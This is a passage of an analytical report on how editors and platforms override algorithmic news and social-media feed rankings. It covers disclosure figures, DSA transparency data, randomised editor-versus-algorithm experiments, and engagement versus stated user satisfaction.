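Engineers can sometimes measure position bias without deliberate experiments. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) uses the differences between ranking formulas that a company has already run, which often put the same item in different slots. But if editors pin a story above the results of every formula, everyone still sees that story in slot 1.

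### Aftenposten's training data

Aftenposten retrains the model behind its personal relevance score every three hours, using 21 days of behaviour on its front page. A click can therefore influence up to 168 successive models. Holzleitner and colleagues list two filters, which limit the training data to subscribers and to articles with at least 100 clicks in that period. Neither filter removes clicks on articles that editors place by hand.

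The team removed clicks on hand-placed articles when it analysed its personalisation test, so Aftenposten can evidently tell those articles from the rest. The team does not say whether it also removes the clicks before training, and it omits details of the model for confidentiality.

If the clicks remain, the 100-click minimum favours articles that editors placed in the top four slots, because those slots get the most attention. An article far down the page may be seen by too few readers to qualify, even if it appeals strongly to those who see it.

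Removing hand-placed articles would also discard good evidence that the model uses to find subscribers with similar habits. The top slots mainly distort comparisons between articles, not between readers. If everyone sees an article in the same slot, and one subscriber clicks on it while another does not, its position cannot explain the difference, though how often each of them visits may.

A more direct effect could come from Aftenposten's popularity score, which counts clicks without adjusting for position. An article that moves from an editors' slot into the automated part of the page could keep the clicks it got in the editors' slot. In 1,000 visits to the example feed, P gets 30 clicks while pinned to slot 1 and C gets 18 in slot 4, so P would have the higher popularity score. Aftenposten's performance score would partly offset this, because it uses click-through rates and counts only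 articles that appeared on screen, but it has half the weight of the popularity score.

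## How often overrides occur

How much hand-placed stories distort a model's training data depends partly on how common they are. The available figures measure different things. For example, the Globe and Mail figure is the share of content that software places (99 per cent), while the TikTok figure is the share of views that go to heated videos (1 to 2 per cent). Four rates are especially easy to confuse.

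### Four rates

The intervention count is the number of times a day people change the feed by hand. The slot share is the proportion of slots that people fill. The impression share is the proportion of impressions, or of views on a video platform, that go to items people placed. The displacement rate is the proportion of slots in which the model would have shown something else.

In the example feed, reserving any one of the five slots gives a slot share of 20 per cent, but the impression share depends on the slot's position. A user looks at an average of 2.5 slots per visit, the sum of the five examination probabilities. Slot 1 accounts for 1.0 of those looks, or 40 per cent, and slot 5 for 0.2, or 8 per cent. If the software instead logs an impression for every slot on each page load, each slot's impression share is 20 per cent, the same as its slot share.

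The table shows the four rates for one day, counting an impression only when someone looks at the slot.

| Override | Interventions | Slot share | Impression share | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P pinned to slot 1 all day | 1 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| A pinned to slot 1 all day | 1 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| P pinned to slot 5 all day | 1 | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| A new story in slot 5 every hour, none of which the model would have shown | 24 | 20% | 8% | 20% |
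| An existing standing rule that excludes A | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Pinning P in slot 1 gives a displacement rate of 100 per cent because every other story moves down a slot, even though P is the only new story on the page. A publisher that counted new stories instead of changed slots would report 20 per cent for the same pin. Pinning A, which the model already ranks first, has the same entries in the first three columns but changes nothing that readers see.

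The standing rule has the opposite pattern. Nobody touches the feed that day and no slot holds a story that a person placed, but without A every other story moves up, so all five slots differ from the model's list. A publisher that relied mainly on rules could truthfully report almost no human intervention even if its readers saw a very different page from the one its model would have produced.

### The disclosed figures

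Most of the public figures come from organisations describing their own systems. The highest figure appears in Mather Economics' *The Globe and Mail and Sophi Automation*, an undated page from the company that now sells the newspaper's software. Forbes made the figures for TikTok public in *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023).

| Organisation | Figure | Denominator | Date | Source |
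|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globe and Mail | Software places more than 99% | Content on its digital pages | Undated | Mather Economics |
| Aftenposten | Software selects up to 90% | Front-page articles that remain after hand placement | Around the winter of 2023–24 | Holzleitner and colleagues |
| New York Times | Algorithms help to programme nearly half | Home page | October 2024 | Nieman Lab |
| New York Times | Updates fell by a third | Daily updates to the features module | Spring 2024 | Nieman Lab |
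| TikTok | Heated videos get 1–2% | Total daily video views | Undated document, made public in January 2023 | Gizmodo, citing Forbes |
| TikTok | Promoted videos make up about 0.002% | Videos in For You feeds | January 2023 | TikTok's statement to Gizmodo |

The newspapers' percentages are slot shares, or something close to them, while TikTok's 1 to 2 per cent is an impression share. Subtracting the newspapers' figures from 100 leaves 1 per cent for the Globe and Mail, 10 per cent for Aftenposten and half for the Times, but these remainders and TikTok's figure are not comparable measures of how much people control. None of the figures is a displacement rate, which would measure how often people changed what users would otherwise have seen.

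Standing rules also override the ranking of stories that count as placed by software. The Globe and Mail's entry for the Online Journalism Awards says that editors set how old articles on each page can be and how many should come from each section. It adds that facial-recognition software makes the faces on parts of the home page reflect the diversity of voices in Canada.

Aftenposten's figure of up to 90 per cent is the share of "remaining" front-page articles that software selects, but "remaining" is ambiguous. It could mean every article below the editors' four fixed slots. If so, and if the three or four other hand-placed articles make up the 10 per cent that software doesn't select, the page has 34 to 44 articles and editors place about a fifth of them. If it means every article except the seven or eight placed by hand, software also leaves at least a tenth of the rest unselected, and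 the editors' share is larger. The 90 per cent is a maximum, so the average could be lower.

The Times's "nearly half" could refer to modules, stories or screen space. It covers modules that algorithms help to fill, including ones where editors choose the pool of stories, rate them or pin one to the top. The other half can't be counted as overrides, because a slot that editors have always filled by hand may have no model ranking to override. To calculate a displacement rate for that half, the Times would first have to run a model on it and record the result without showing it to readers.

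The fall in daily updates is the only figure in the table that concerns the number of interventions, and it is given without a baseline. Updates could have fallen from 30 a day to 20, or from three to two. The fall also does not show that overrides became less common, because before the change editors ran the features module by hand and had no algorithm to override.

TikTok's figure of 0.002 per cent of "videos" is compatible with the internal document's figure of 1 to 2 per cent of daily views if "videos" means distinct videos, each counted once, and both figures describe the same feeds. Heated videos would then get between 500 and 1,000 times as many views as the average video. But if TikTok meant 0.002 per cent of all the times a video appears in a feed, the figures conflict. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would see a heated one about every 250 days by TikTok's figure, but two to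 four a day by the document's. TikTok's statement was about content promoted in the United States, while the document may have covered a larger area. The document called 1 to 2 per cent a "large portion" of daily views that could significantly affect the company's core metrics.

### Checking the Globe and Mail's 99 per cent

Sources differ on what The Globe and Mail's 99 per cent figure measures. According to the award entry, Sophi curates 99 per cent of the newspaper's content. Mather Economics says it places more than 99 per cent of the content on the newspaper's digital pages. Hermida and Simon write in *AI in the Newsroom* that by 2020 the newspaper had deployed Sophi across 99 per cent of its digital properties. This last figure measures how much of the website uses Sophi, and it could be accurate even if editors still placed many of the stories. On the home page, for example, Sophi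 works below three story packages that editors choose.

Even the strictest version of the claim would allow a lot of editorial control. Suppose a website has 120 pages, each with the same five slots as the example feed. Editors fill the top three slots on the home page and the business page, and software fills the rest. Editors then place six of the 600 stories, so the publisher can correctly report that software places 99 per cent. But the top three slots get 80 per cent of the looks on a page. If those two pages receive 60 per cent of all visits, stories chosen by editors get 48 per cent of the looks on the whole site.

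Hermida and Simon offer the most independent view of Sophi, as they work at universities and declare no competing interests. However, they did not measure the 99 per cent figure themselves but took it from an academic study that Hermida co-wrote. They used BuiltWith, a service that detects the software running on websites, to find news sites with Sophi on one day in March 2022 and another in April 2024. Their search confirms that the Globe and Mail was still using Sophi in 2024, but BuiltWith cannot detect how many slots the software fills or how often an editor changes the result.

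Hermida and Simon also searched a news database and analysed 55 articles about Sophi. The articles often mentioned that editors could override the software, and most were very positive. But much of the coverage seemed to draw on press releases and award announcements, so they warn that it may reflect the marketing of Sophi more than publishers' experience of it. For several years they asked to interview editors, journalists and technologists involved in Sophi at the Globe and Mail, without success. The 99 per cent figure therefore still comes only from the newspaper, although other publications have repeated it.

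The study also gives reasons not to apply the figure to other newspapers. BuiltWith found Sophi on 49 news sites in 2022 and 55 in 2024, but these included several addresses for the same publication, and the number of media groups using it fell from 12 to seven. In 2024, 47 of the 55 sites were local or regional. The Globe and Mail was the only national publication to appear in both years. Hermida and Simon suggest that local publishers may accept more automation because they have less money and a smaller reputation to risk. They also cite earlier research in which concern about editorial control limited the use of recommenders at Nordic national newspapers. If they are right, overrides may be more common at large national titles than at a chain's local papers, but these site counts cannot test this.

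The Globe and Mail had a commercial reason to publish a high figure. It sold Sophi to other publishers, made it a separate company in 2022, and sold that company to Mather Economics in August 2023. Mather's page presents the newspaper to potential customers as a success story and credits Sophi with a 17 per cent rise in click-through rates from the home page.

TikTok gave the 0.002 per cent figure while trying to reassure the US government that nobody was manipulating its feed, so it had a reason to prefer a low number. The internal document is more convincing because TikTok did not write it for the public, although staff who ran heating might have overstated its importance to their colleagues.

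The figures for the Times and Aftenposten come from interested parties, although neither newspaper was advertising a product. The Times article was written by the team that built the algorithms. Schibsted, which owns both Aftenposten and its recommendation system, employs three of the Aftenposten study's six authors. Both accounts stress that editors remain in charge, whereas Mather Economics stresses how little editors have left to do. A ranking of the newspapers by these figures would partly reflect what they wanted their audiences to believe.

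### Demotions in the EU's database

The European Union has a public record of some overrides on social platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms send a "statement of reasons" to a database run by the European Commission when they restrict content or accounts. In July 2026, a search of the database returned about 3.07 billion statements from the previous six months, or roughly 17 million a day.

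Many of the statements in the DSA Transparency Database may have nothing to do with feeds. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) report that Google Shopping submitted 68 per cent of all statements in the first 100 days. They analysed the 353 million from eight large social platforms and report that about 85 per cent of these restricted the visibility of content, while the rest restricted an account or a service.

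Platforms can report several visibility restrictions, including demotion, removal, disabling, labels and age limits. Demotion was not the most common on any of the eight platforms. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube most often reported removal, and Snapchat most often reported disabling. On Pinterest and X the most common entry was "other", which could include measures that another platform would call demotion.

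Demotions could still be numerous. If they made up only 1 per cent of TikTok's visibility restrictions, that would be about 1.8 million in 100 days.

An exact count of demotions would not give any of the four rates, because the database records restrictions but not the total number of posts in people's feeds. The number of people a demoted post would otherwise have reached could also vary widely. The database omits boosts and pins because they do not restrict anything. Platforms must also say whether the restricted content was illegal or broke their terms. A rule such as X's lower score for posts from accounts a user does not follow fits neither description, although it affects far more lists than most individual demotions.

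The statements also do not show how often a person intervened. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million statements from the same eight platforms over the four months to 25 January 2024 and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. An automatic demotion can still be an override, like any standing rule. But one policy change could produce a million statements, and a moderator who reviews a post and leaves it alone produces none.

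Some of the data are hard to believe. X submitted about 466,000 statements in the first 100 days, but its transparency report lists 2.05 million moderation actions in a partly overlapping period of 54 days. X also claimed in its statements that it always acted on the day the content appeared and never used automation, but its transparency report attributes 36.5 per cent of its actions on content to automated means.

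These problems have persisted. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight platforms between March and October 2024. X was still reporting no delay and almost no automation. On average, the platforms put about 41 per cent of their statements in a vague category for content outside the scope of the service, compared with 43 per cent in the first 100 days. Instagram submitted 301 million statements in those eight months, about 15 times as many per day as in the earlier period. The increase might reflect more moderation or a change in what Instagram's owner, Meta, chose to report.

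The period included the June 2024 European Parliament elections, for which platforms had claimed to take special measures. Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change in the number or timing of statements. They caution that platforms may still have acted, since preventive or internal measures might not produce statements. For example, a temporary change to the ranking of all political posts might not produce one, because it would not be a decision about any particular post. The database could therefore miss overrides that greatly affected what people saw before voting.

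### A log that would measure displacement

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) identifies a further limit of the EU's format. A statement gives the start date of a restriction and can give its end date, but it has no field for what the restriction depends on or whether someone else could derive it again. Nobody can use it to work out where a demoted post would have appeared. *Record Sufficiency* does not consider this a defect, because the database is meant to provide transparency at very large scale and must exclude personal data.

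A publisher or platform could measure displacement with its own log. For a random sample of visits, the software would save the list that the user saw and the list that the model would have shown. It would also need to save:

- the candidate pool, the scores and the version of the model
- every pin, boost, demotion and standing rule that applied
- the person or team responsible for each one, with its start and end times
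- which slots appeared on the user's screen

Producing the model's list would take little computation, because the software has already scored most of the candidates and only has to sort them again. Items that a rule removed before scoring would still need to be scored. Both lists should keep the advertisements and apply the user's own blocks, since these are not overrides.

A small sample of 10,000 independent visits would usually put the estimated share of visits with a changed list within one percentage point of the true figure. But visits on the same day tend to share the same pins, so the sample should cover several weeks.

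Working out which override caused a difference is harder. Suppose two standing rules both exclude A from the example feed. If engineers switch off only one rule, the other still excludes A, so each rule appears to have no effect. If they switch off both, all five slots change. Because the separate effects may not add up to the total, the log should include a list with every override switched off as well as lists with one switched off at a time.

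Such a log would measure only the immediate effect of overrides, because the model that produces the comparison list has usually learned from clicks on overridden feeds. It would also contain people's individual feeds, so outsiders could see only totals or anonymised extracts. A useful summary of heated videos would give their number and their share of views for the same country and period. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating would be "a first step".

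VG logged whether an editor placed each article, and Aftenposten logs which articles appear on screen. A publisher that logged both could calculate its slot share and impression share. To calculate its displacement rate, it would also have to save the list that its model would have shown.

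## Where editors' choices differ from engagement signals

Researchers can measure how far editorial judgement departs from engagement signals by comparing an editor's list of stories with a model's. The result depends heavily on the measure, because two lists can hold the same stories in a different order, or different stories about the same subjects. It also depends on whether the editors saw what readers were clicking before they chose.

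### Measures of divergence

The simplest measure is overlap, the share of items that appear at the top of both lists. The model sorts the example feed by click probability as A, B, C, D, E. An editor might order the same items C, A, B, E, D. The top three contain the same items, so their overlap is 100 per cent. The overlap is 50 per cent for the top two and zero for the first slot.

Kendall's tau compares the whole order, one pair of items at a time. Five items make ten pairs. The editor reverses three of them by putting C above A, C above B and E above D, and leaves the other seven as the model had them:

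tau = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4

Identical orders have a tau of 1 and opposite orders a tau of −1. Random orders average zero, but in a short list their tau is often well above zero. Of the 120 ways to arrange five items, 29 have a tau of 0.4 or more, so a tau of 0.4 from a single five-item feed would be weak evidence that the editor and the model agree.

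Tau counts every pair equally, although people look at the top of a feed more than the bottom. The order A, B, E, D, C has the same tau as the editor's order, 0.4, but it keeps the first two items in place and reduces expected clicks by only 2 per cent. The editor's order reduces them by 11 per cent, from 0.195 per visit to 0.174.

Researchers also need to correct the engagement order for position. If the page follows the editor's order, the raw click rates are 6.0 per cent for C in slot 1, 6.0 for A, 3.2 for B, 1.2 for E and 1.0 for D. Ranking the items by these rates matches the editor's order on nine pairs and ties on the tenth, so tau rises to 0.9 because of the layout.

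Tau needs the same items in both lists. When an editor and a model choose different stories, researchers can compare the overall make-up of the lists instead. They can apply the Gini index to articles, as the Aftenposten study did to sections, to see whether a few take most of the impressions. Shannon entropy shows how evenly a list covers its topics:

entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

The sum runs over the topics. A list with only one topic has an entropy of 0, and a list divided equally among four topics has an entropy of 1.39. Neither measure shows whether two lists contain the same stories. If an editor and a model each pick two political stories and two sports stories, their lists have the same entropy even if they share no stories.

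Editors also disagree with one another. A tau of 0.4 between an editor and a model would be unremarkable if two editors in the same newsroom typically had the same tau. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) had 30 experienced editors independently rate the same articles to measure how far they agreed. But it compared their ratings with those of large language models, not with clicks.

In *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) inferred editors' priorities from the position and size of articles on US news sites. They trained a separate model for each outlet to predict which of two neighbouring articles its editors would make more prominent, then used the models for nine outlets to sort the same lists of 1,000 articles. The rankings for right-wing Breitbart and left-wing Mother Jones were among the most similar, as measured by Kendall's tau, although the two outlets cover different topics.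 But Breitbart's model was among the least accurate, and Welsh and colleagues hesitate to draw firm conclusions without asking real editors to rank the lists.

### VG's paywalled articles

Klimashevskaia and colleagues compared the editors' choices on the front page of the Norwegian newspaper VG with the algorithm's. Their data for June 2023 cover more than 50,000 users and 272 paywalled soft-news articles.

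| Measure | Editors | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration on a few articles (Gini index) | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Average popularity of articles shown | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Topic diversity (entropy) | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Mismatch with the reader's usual topics | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Mismatch with the popularity of the reader's usual articles | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Click-through rate | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Editors concentrated on fewer and more popular articles, while the algorithm showed more niche ones. Their topic diversity hardly differed. If the study used natural logarithms, the editors' entropy was equivalent to 2.8 equally common topics and the algorithm's to 3.0, out of the four topics in the data.

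The two mismatch measures compare the articles a reader was shown with that reader's past preferences, and zero means a perfect match. The editors matched the popularity of the articles readers usually read more closely than the algorithm did, which is surprising because only the algorithm personalised its choices. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that popular articles may interest most people.

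Part of the difference in concentration comes from personalisation rather than the editors' taste. If an editor picks one of ten articles and shows it to everyone in a slot, that article gets all the slot's impressions. If software matches the ten articles to ten equal groups of readers, each article gets a tenth. The Gini index is 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second, even if the editor would have made the same ten matches given the chance.

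The popularity figures have a similar weakness. The study measured an article's popularity by its clicks during the month, and an article that editors show to everyone has more chances to be clicked. Editors' choices would therefore look more popular than the algorithm's even if all the articles were equally appealing.

The click-through rates are published as proportions rounded to two decimal places, so the true difference could be almost nothing (2.4 versus 2.6 per cent) or quite large (1.6 versus 3.4 per cent).

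Even with more precise figures, the study would not show whether editors or algorithms choose stories better. It left out hard news, where editors have the most reason to depart from what readers click on. VG's algorithm ranked articles by how likely they were to persuade someone to subscribe, rather than to get clicks. It also stopped showing readers articles they had repeatedly ignored, which could raise its click-through rate even if it chose stories no better than editors did.

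Articles were also not randomly assigned to the editors and the algorithm. Editors sometimes had earlier access to articles likely to be popular, and the algorithm could not repeat their choices, so it may have been choosing from what was left after the editors picked the obvious successes.

### A randomised test in Germany

A field experiment at a large German news site randomised who chose the article in a particular slot. The site had more than 20 million visitors a month, no paywall, and earned most of its money from advertising. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), published in *Management Science*, reports the main results. An earlier version (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes the design and estimates more fully.

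According to the trial's registry entry, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), the experiment ran from 1 December 2017 to 30 April 2018. The entry is dated after the experiment, so it probably did not commit the researchers to particular analyses in advance.

Software randomly chose one of two versions of the home page for each session. In one, editors determined the whole order, which was the same for everyone. In the other, the first three articles stayed the same, but an algorithm chose the fourth from the rest of the roughly 80 articles editors had put on the page. The articles below it kept their relative order. A new session began when a reader reloaded the home page or had been inactive for half an hour, so the same person could see both versions in one day.

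The experiment therefore tested whether editors or the algorithm should fill slot 4, which received about 3 per cent of the site's clicks. It did not test whether software should choose the top story or decide which stories belonged on the home page. The algorithm departed considerably from the editors' order, typically moving its chosen story up ten slots.

The publisher based the algorithm on a method that Google engineers had developed for Google News. It first scored categories of news, several hundred of them in some cases, and then picked an article from the category with the highest score. Leaving out a term for how often the reader clicks at all, the score is:

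score(category) = current share × (N × r + G) / (N + G)

The current share is the category's share of everyone's recent clicks. N is the number of clicks the reader has made, and r is the reader's past interest in the category compared with the average reader's. G is a constant that has the same effect as adding imaginary clicks by an average reader, which keeps a new reader's first few clicks from counting too much.

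Suppose politics currently gets 40 per cent of clicks and sport 20 per cent. One reader has three times the average interest in sport and half the average interest in politics, and G is 10. Before the reader clicks on anything, politics scores 0.40 and sport 0.20. After five clicks, both score 0.33. After 50 clicks, sport scores 0.53 and politics 0.23, so the reader gets a sports story.

| Sessions compared | Effect of the algorithm on clicks in slot 4 |
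|---|---|
| All sessions | −1.1% |
| Each reader's sessions with and without the algorithm | About +4% |
| Readers with 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| Six days without fresh personal data | −11% |
| Days with unusually high demand for a category | About −3% |

The first two rows have opposite signs because they cover different people. The second compares readers only with themselves, so it excludes anyone who appeared just once, which removes about 11 per cent of sessions. The algorithm had no personal data on those visitors and did badly with them. Claussen and colleagues give more prominence to the 4 per cent figure, which is a better guide to how returning readers responded. The 1.1 per cent loss is more relevant to a publisher deciding whether to switch the algorithm on for everyone.

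Whether the algorithm pays for itself can depend on which figure is used. Claussen and colleagues assumed that the whole site would see the same gain as returning readers, 3.75 per cent before rounding. That would produce 4.5 million extra clicks a month and about $18,000 in advertising revenue, compared with about $7,200 to employ a data scientist. The same calculation using the 1.1 per cent loss gives a drop in revenue of about $5,400 a month.

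### When editors got more clicks

Editors' choices got more clicks than the algorithm's from readers who had visited up to three times since the experiment began. After about five visits the algorithm did better, and its advantage grew until about 50 visits and then levelled off. The median number of visits was 16. For new readers, the algorithm could use only the current trend, and editors made better use of what they knew about the day's news.

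Claussen and colleagues measured how much each person's reading before the experiment differed from everyone else's. Among new visitors with typical tastes, the algorithm did about as well as the editors. It did worse among those with unusual tastes, but improved more for them as it collected data.

A programming error showed how quickly personal data go out of date. Someone had hard-coded the year as 2017, so in January 2018 the software looked for data from January 2017 and found none. For six days it relied on readers' activity from December. Its choices got 11 per cent fewer clicks than the editors' choices over that period, and the results got worse each day. Readers with a long history on the site were less affected.

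Claussen and colleagues also conclude that editors did better on days with surprising news, but their estimates support this only for some events. When German athletes won gold medals at the 2018 Winter Olympics, the editors' version got more clicks on sports articles in slot 4. The algorithm kept its lead on political articles, though that lead shrank by 12 per cent during surprising news about the formation of a government and by 62 per cent around a prominent resignation.

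A broader test gives clearer support. On the 20 per cent of days when demand for at least one category was unusually high, the algorithm's estimated effect changed from a gain of 4 per cent to a loss of about 3 per cent. This may be partly because the algorithm chooses by category. It can predict that someone likes politics, but it cannot distinguish a chancellor's resignation from a routine committee meeting. A more recent model that also uses headlines might do better, so the results are stronger evidence about this algorithm than about algorithms in general.

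### Broad and narrow information

Peukert and colleagues explain these results with a simple theoretical model of what the editor and the algorithm each know. The editor has broad information, some of it private, but cannot tailor choices to each reader. The algorithm can, using information that is detailed but potentially narrow. In Kizielewicz (2023), *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?*, a press release about the study, researcher Ananya Sen described the editor's side as knowledge built up over a career.

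In an invented example, a slot can hold either a political story or a sports story. Among half the readers, 10 per cent would click on the political story and 2 per cent on the sports story. Among the other half, 4 per cent would click on the political story and 10 per cent on the sports story. An editor who has to show everyone the same story should choose the political one, which 7 per cent of all readers would click on. Software guesses which half each reader belongs to and picks a story accordingly.

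| | Editor's choice for everyone | Software that guesses right half the time | Software that guesses right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 7.0% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| Day of a minister's resignation | 12.0% | 9.0% | 10.6% |

On the day of the resignation, 12 per cent of all readers would click on the political story. The editor realises this at once and shows it to everyone, while the software keeps showing sport to people who usually prefer it. Even the better version of the software therefore gets fewer clicks than the editor. On an ordinary day, the software gets more clicks than the editor if it predicts correctly for more than 57 per cent of readers.

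The publisher can do better still by combining the editor's choice with the software's. If half the readers are new and half are regulars, and the software guesses right half the time for new readers and 90 per cent of the time for regulars, the software alone averages 7.9 per cent on an ordinary day. Giving new readers the editor's choice raises the average to 8.15 per cent, which is 16 per cent more than the editor would get alone but only 3 per cent more than the software would.

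Peukert and colleagues calculate that the best combination of editors and algorithm could increase clicks by up to 13 per cent. This figure is a calculated upper limit, not a measured effect. If the increase applied only to slot 4, it would add about 0.4 per cent to the site's total clicks.

The best combination also depends on the editors. Kizielewicz reports that more experienced editors did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones, so a rule that gives new readers the editors' choice might work better on some shifts than on others. According to the release, the findings may apply only to ad-funded news sites.

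### Diversity and hard news

Claussen and colleagues measured how narrowly each person read with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the share of a reader's clicks in each category. Someone who divides their clicks equally between politics and sport has an index of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and someone who clicks only on sport has an index of 1. In slot 4, the average reader's index was about 6 per cent higher with the algorithm than with the editors. The effect grew with the number of visits and was larger for people who had read narrowly before the experiment.

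The 6 per cent refers to clicks in one slot out of about 80, so the paper goes too far in describing it as evidence that recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole". An algorithm that fills the slot with each reader's favourite category will almost inevitably make clicks there less varied. Someone who gets more sport in slot 4 may still read just as much politics elsewhere on the page.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict VG's, where the algorithm spread impressions over more articles. The German study measured the variety of each person's clicks, while the Gini index for VG covered the whole audience. Personalisation can make individual lists narrower and still show more articles to the audience as a whole, as it did at the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad.

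*Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020) compared two sections of the Apple News app in the United States over two months: Top Stories, which editors selected, and Trending Stories, which an algorithm selected. The editors spread their choices more evenly across publications and picked more stories about policy and international events. The algorithm picked more about celebrities and entertainment.

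At VG, by contrast, topics hardly differed, probably because hard news was outside the comparison. Personalisation helped VG's algorithm spread attention over many articles, but the Apple News audit found little of it in Trending Stories. The audit could not measure readers' clicks, and Apple presumably wanted Trending Stories to differ from Top Stories. The contrast between the two sections may therefore reflect their intended purposes as well as a difference between editorial judgement and engagement.

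### Editors who follow the clicks

Editors often see click data themselves, although all these comparisons treat their choices as separate from engagement signals. Staff at the German site told Claussen and colleagues that the newsroom watched its analytics dashboards quite closely. The categories that editors favoured on the home page also got the most page views. Claussen and colleagues conclude that editors and the algorithm may have had fairly similar aims, although a place on the home page also brings an article more views, whatever the editors' reasons for choosing it.

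Better evidence comes from the articles that the algorithm moved up to slot 4. Those that editors had placed further down the page tended to get fewer clicks, and position cannot explain the difference because all of them were in the same slot. The editors' order seems to have contained information about what the average reader would click on, whether it came from a dashboard or from experience. For readers with a longer history, the algorithm was better at finding articles far down the page that suited them.

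Click data can affect what journalists write as well as where editors place it. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this. Sen and Yildirim (2015) found that stories with more early clicks were more likely to get follow-up coverage. Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022) compared equally newsworthy stories and found that those with more attention on social media got more coverage in mainstream news, especially from outlets that relied on advertising.

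Paying journalists for attention can strengthen the effect. In an experiment by Balbuzanov and colleagues (2025) at a Kenyan news outlet, paying journalists by the click led to less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories. Berger (2026) offered German journalists money for attracting attention, and their headlines became more negative and emotional. An editor choosing from stories written under such incentives might agree closely with an engagement model, because much of the news that would have drawn fewer clicks was never written.

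In the example feed, the editor's first order is C, A, B, E, D, with a tau of 0.4 against the model's order. At noon the dashboard shows A doing well, so the editor moves it above C, which raises tau to 0.6. The editor may still consider C the most important story, but a researcher who collects the page in the afternoon will find a smaller gap between editorial judgement and engagement. To measure the editor's own view, the publisher would have to save the first order, before any clicks arrived. Even that order might reflect what the editor learned from years of watching dashboards.

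Following clicks may also lead editors away from what readers will pay for. Capozza and colleagues describe a study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer (2026), who used quasi-random variation in when readers reached a paywall to find out which articles made them subscribe. Readers were very willing to pay for news on subjects such as local politics and public health, and engagement data severely underestimated their demand for investigative journalism. An editor who gives an investigation more prominence than its clicks justify might therefore be right about what persuades people to subscribe.

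## Satisfaction signals and the case for overriding

An override that reduces clicks can still improve a feed, but only by a standard other than clicks. That standard could be what users say was worth their time, or what an editor thinks they ought to know, whether or not they would ask for it.

### Three standards, three rankings

This example uses items A and P from the example feed and adds Q, a report on a change to the voting rules. Readers of each item answer a survey question about whether it was worth their time. The numbers are again invented.

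| Item | Click probability if examined | Readers who call it worthwhile | Worthwhile reads per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 0.020 |
| P | 3% | 80% | 0.024 |
| Q | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

A model that predicts clicks ranks A first, while one that predicts worthwhile reads multiplies the two percentages and ranks P first, because P's readers are four times as likely to approve of it. This requires no override, as long as the operator collects survey answers and trains on them. Q comes last in both rankings, although its few readers are the most satisfied, and putting it first requires a judgement of public importance.

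The ranking also depends on how the operator turns answers into a score. Sorting only by approval among readers would put Q first, but it would do the same for any story with a tiny, devoted readership. The operator could instead subtract a penalty for each regretted read. If every reader who doesn't call an item worthwhile regrets reading it, A produces 0.080 regretted reads per look, P 0.006 and Q 0.001. Q overtakes A once a regretted read does about a seventh as much harm as a worthwhile read does good. It overtakes P only if the harm is more than three times the good, which seems a harsh penalty for a dull article.

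As with clicks, an editor can also count the value of people seeing a headline. Q should rank above P if one view of Q's headline is worth more than 0.015 worthwhile reads.

### Twitter users rate their own timelines

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between engagement and stated preference in an audit of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline without displaying them. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

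The preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the differences between the two timelines in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
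| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users in the audit slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall, which doesn't support the common claim that engagement ranking fills feeds with things people dislike. On politics, though, the ranking picked angrier tweets, which users valued less than the chronological ones.

Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. An editor who thinks voters should hear from their opponents would have a reason to override this timeline too.

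Many tweets had equal ratings, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer favoured the user's own side more than the other timelines did. A standing rule of this kind would not show users tweets they rated lower, since it only chooses between tweets they rated equally.

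Nobody used the alternative timeline, and half of the pool consisted of tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked. The researchers also sorted by answers people had already given, but an operator has to predict the answers and would get some wrong.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, PNAS, 2026), the paper behind Epstein's comparison of X's two feeds, suggests where the gap may come from. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for the values that the ranking amplified. The posts that people liked and reposted also matched their values. For the posts they replied to, the correlation was close to zero among Republicans and slightly negative among Democrats, perhaps because people reply in order to argue.

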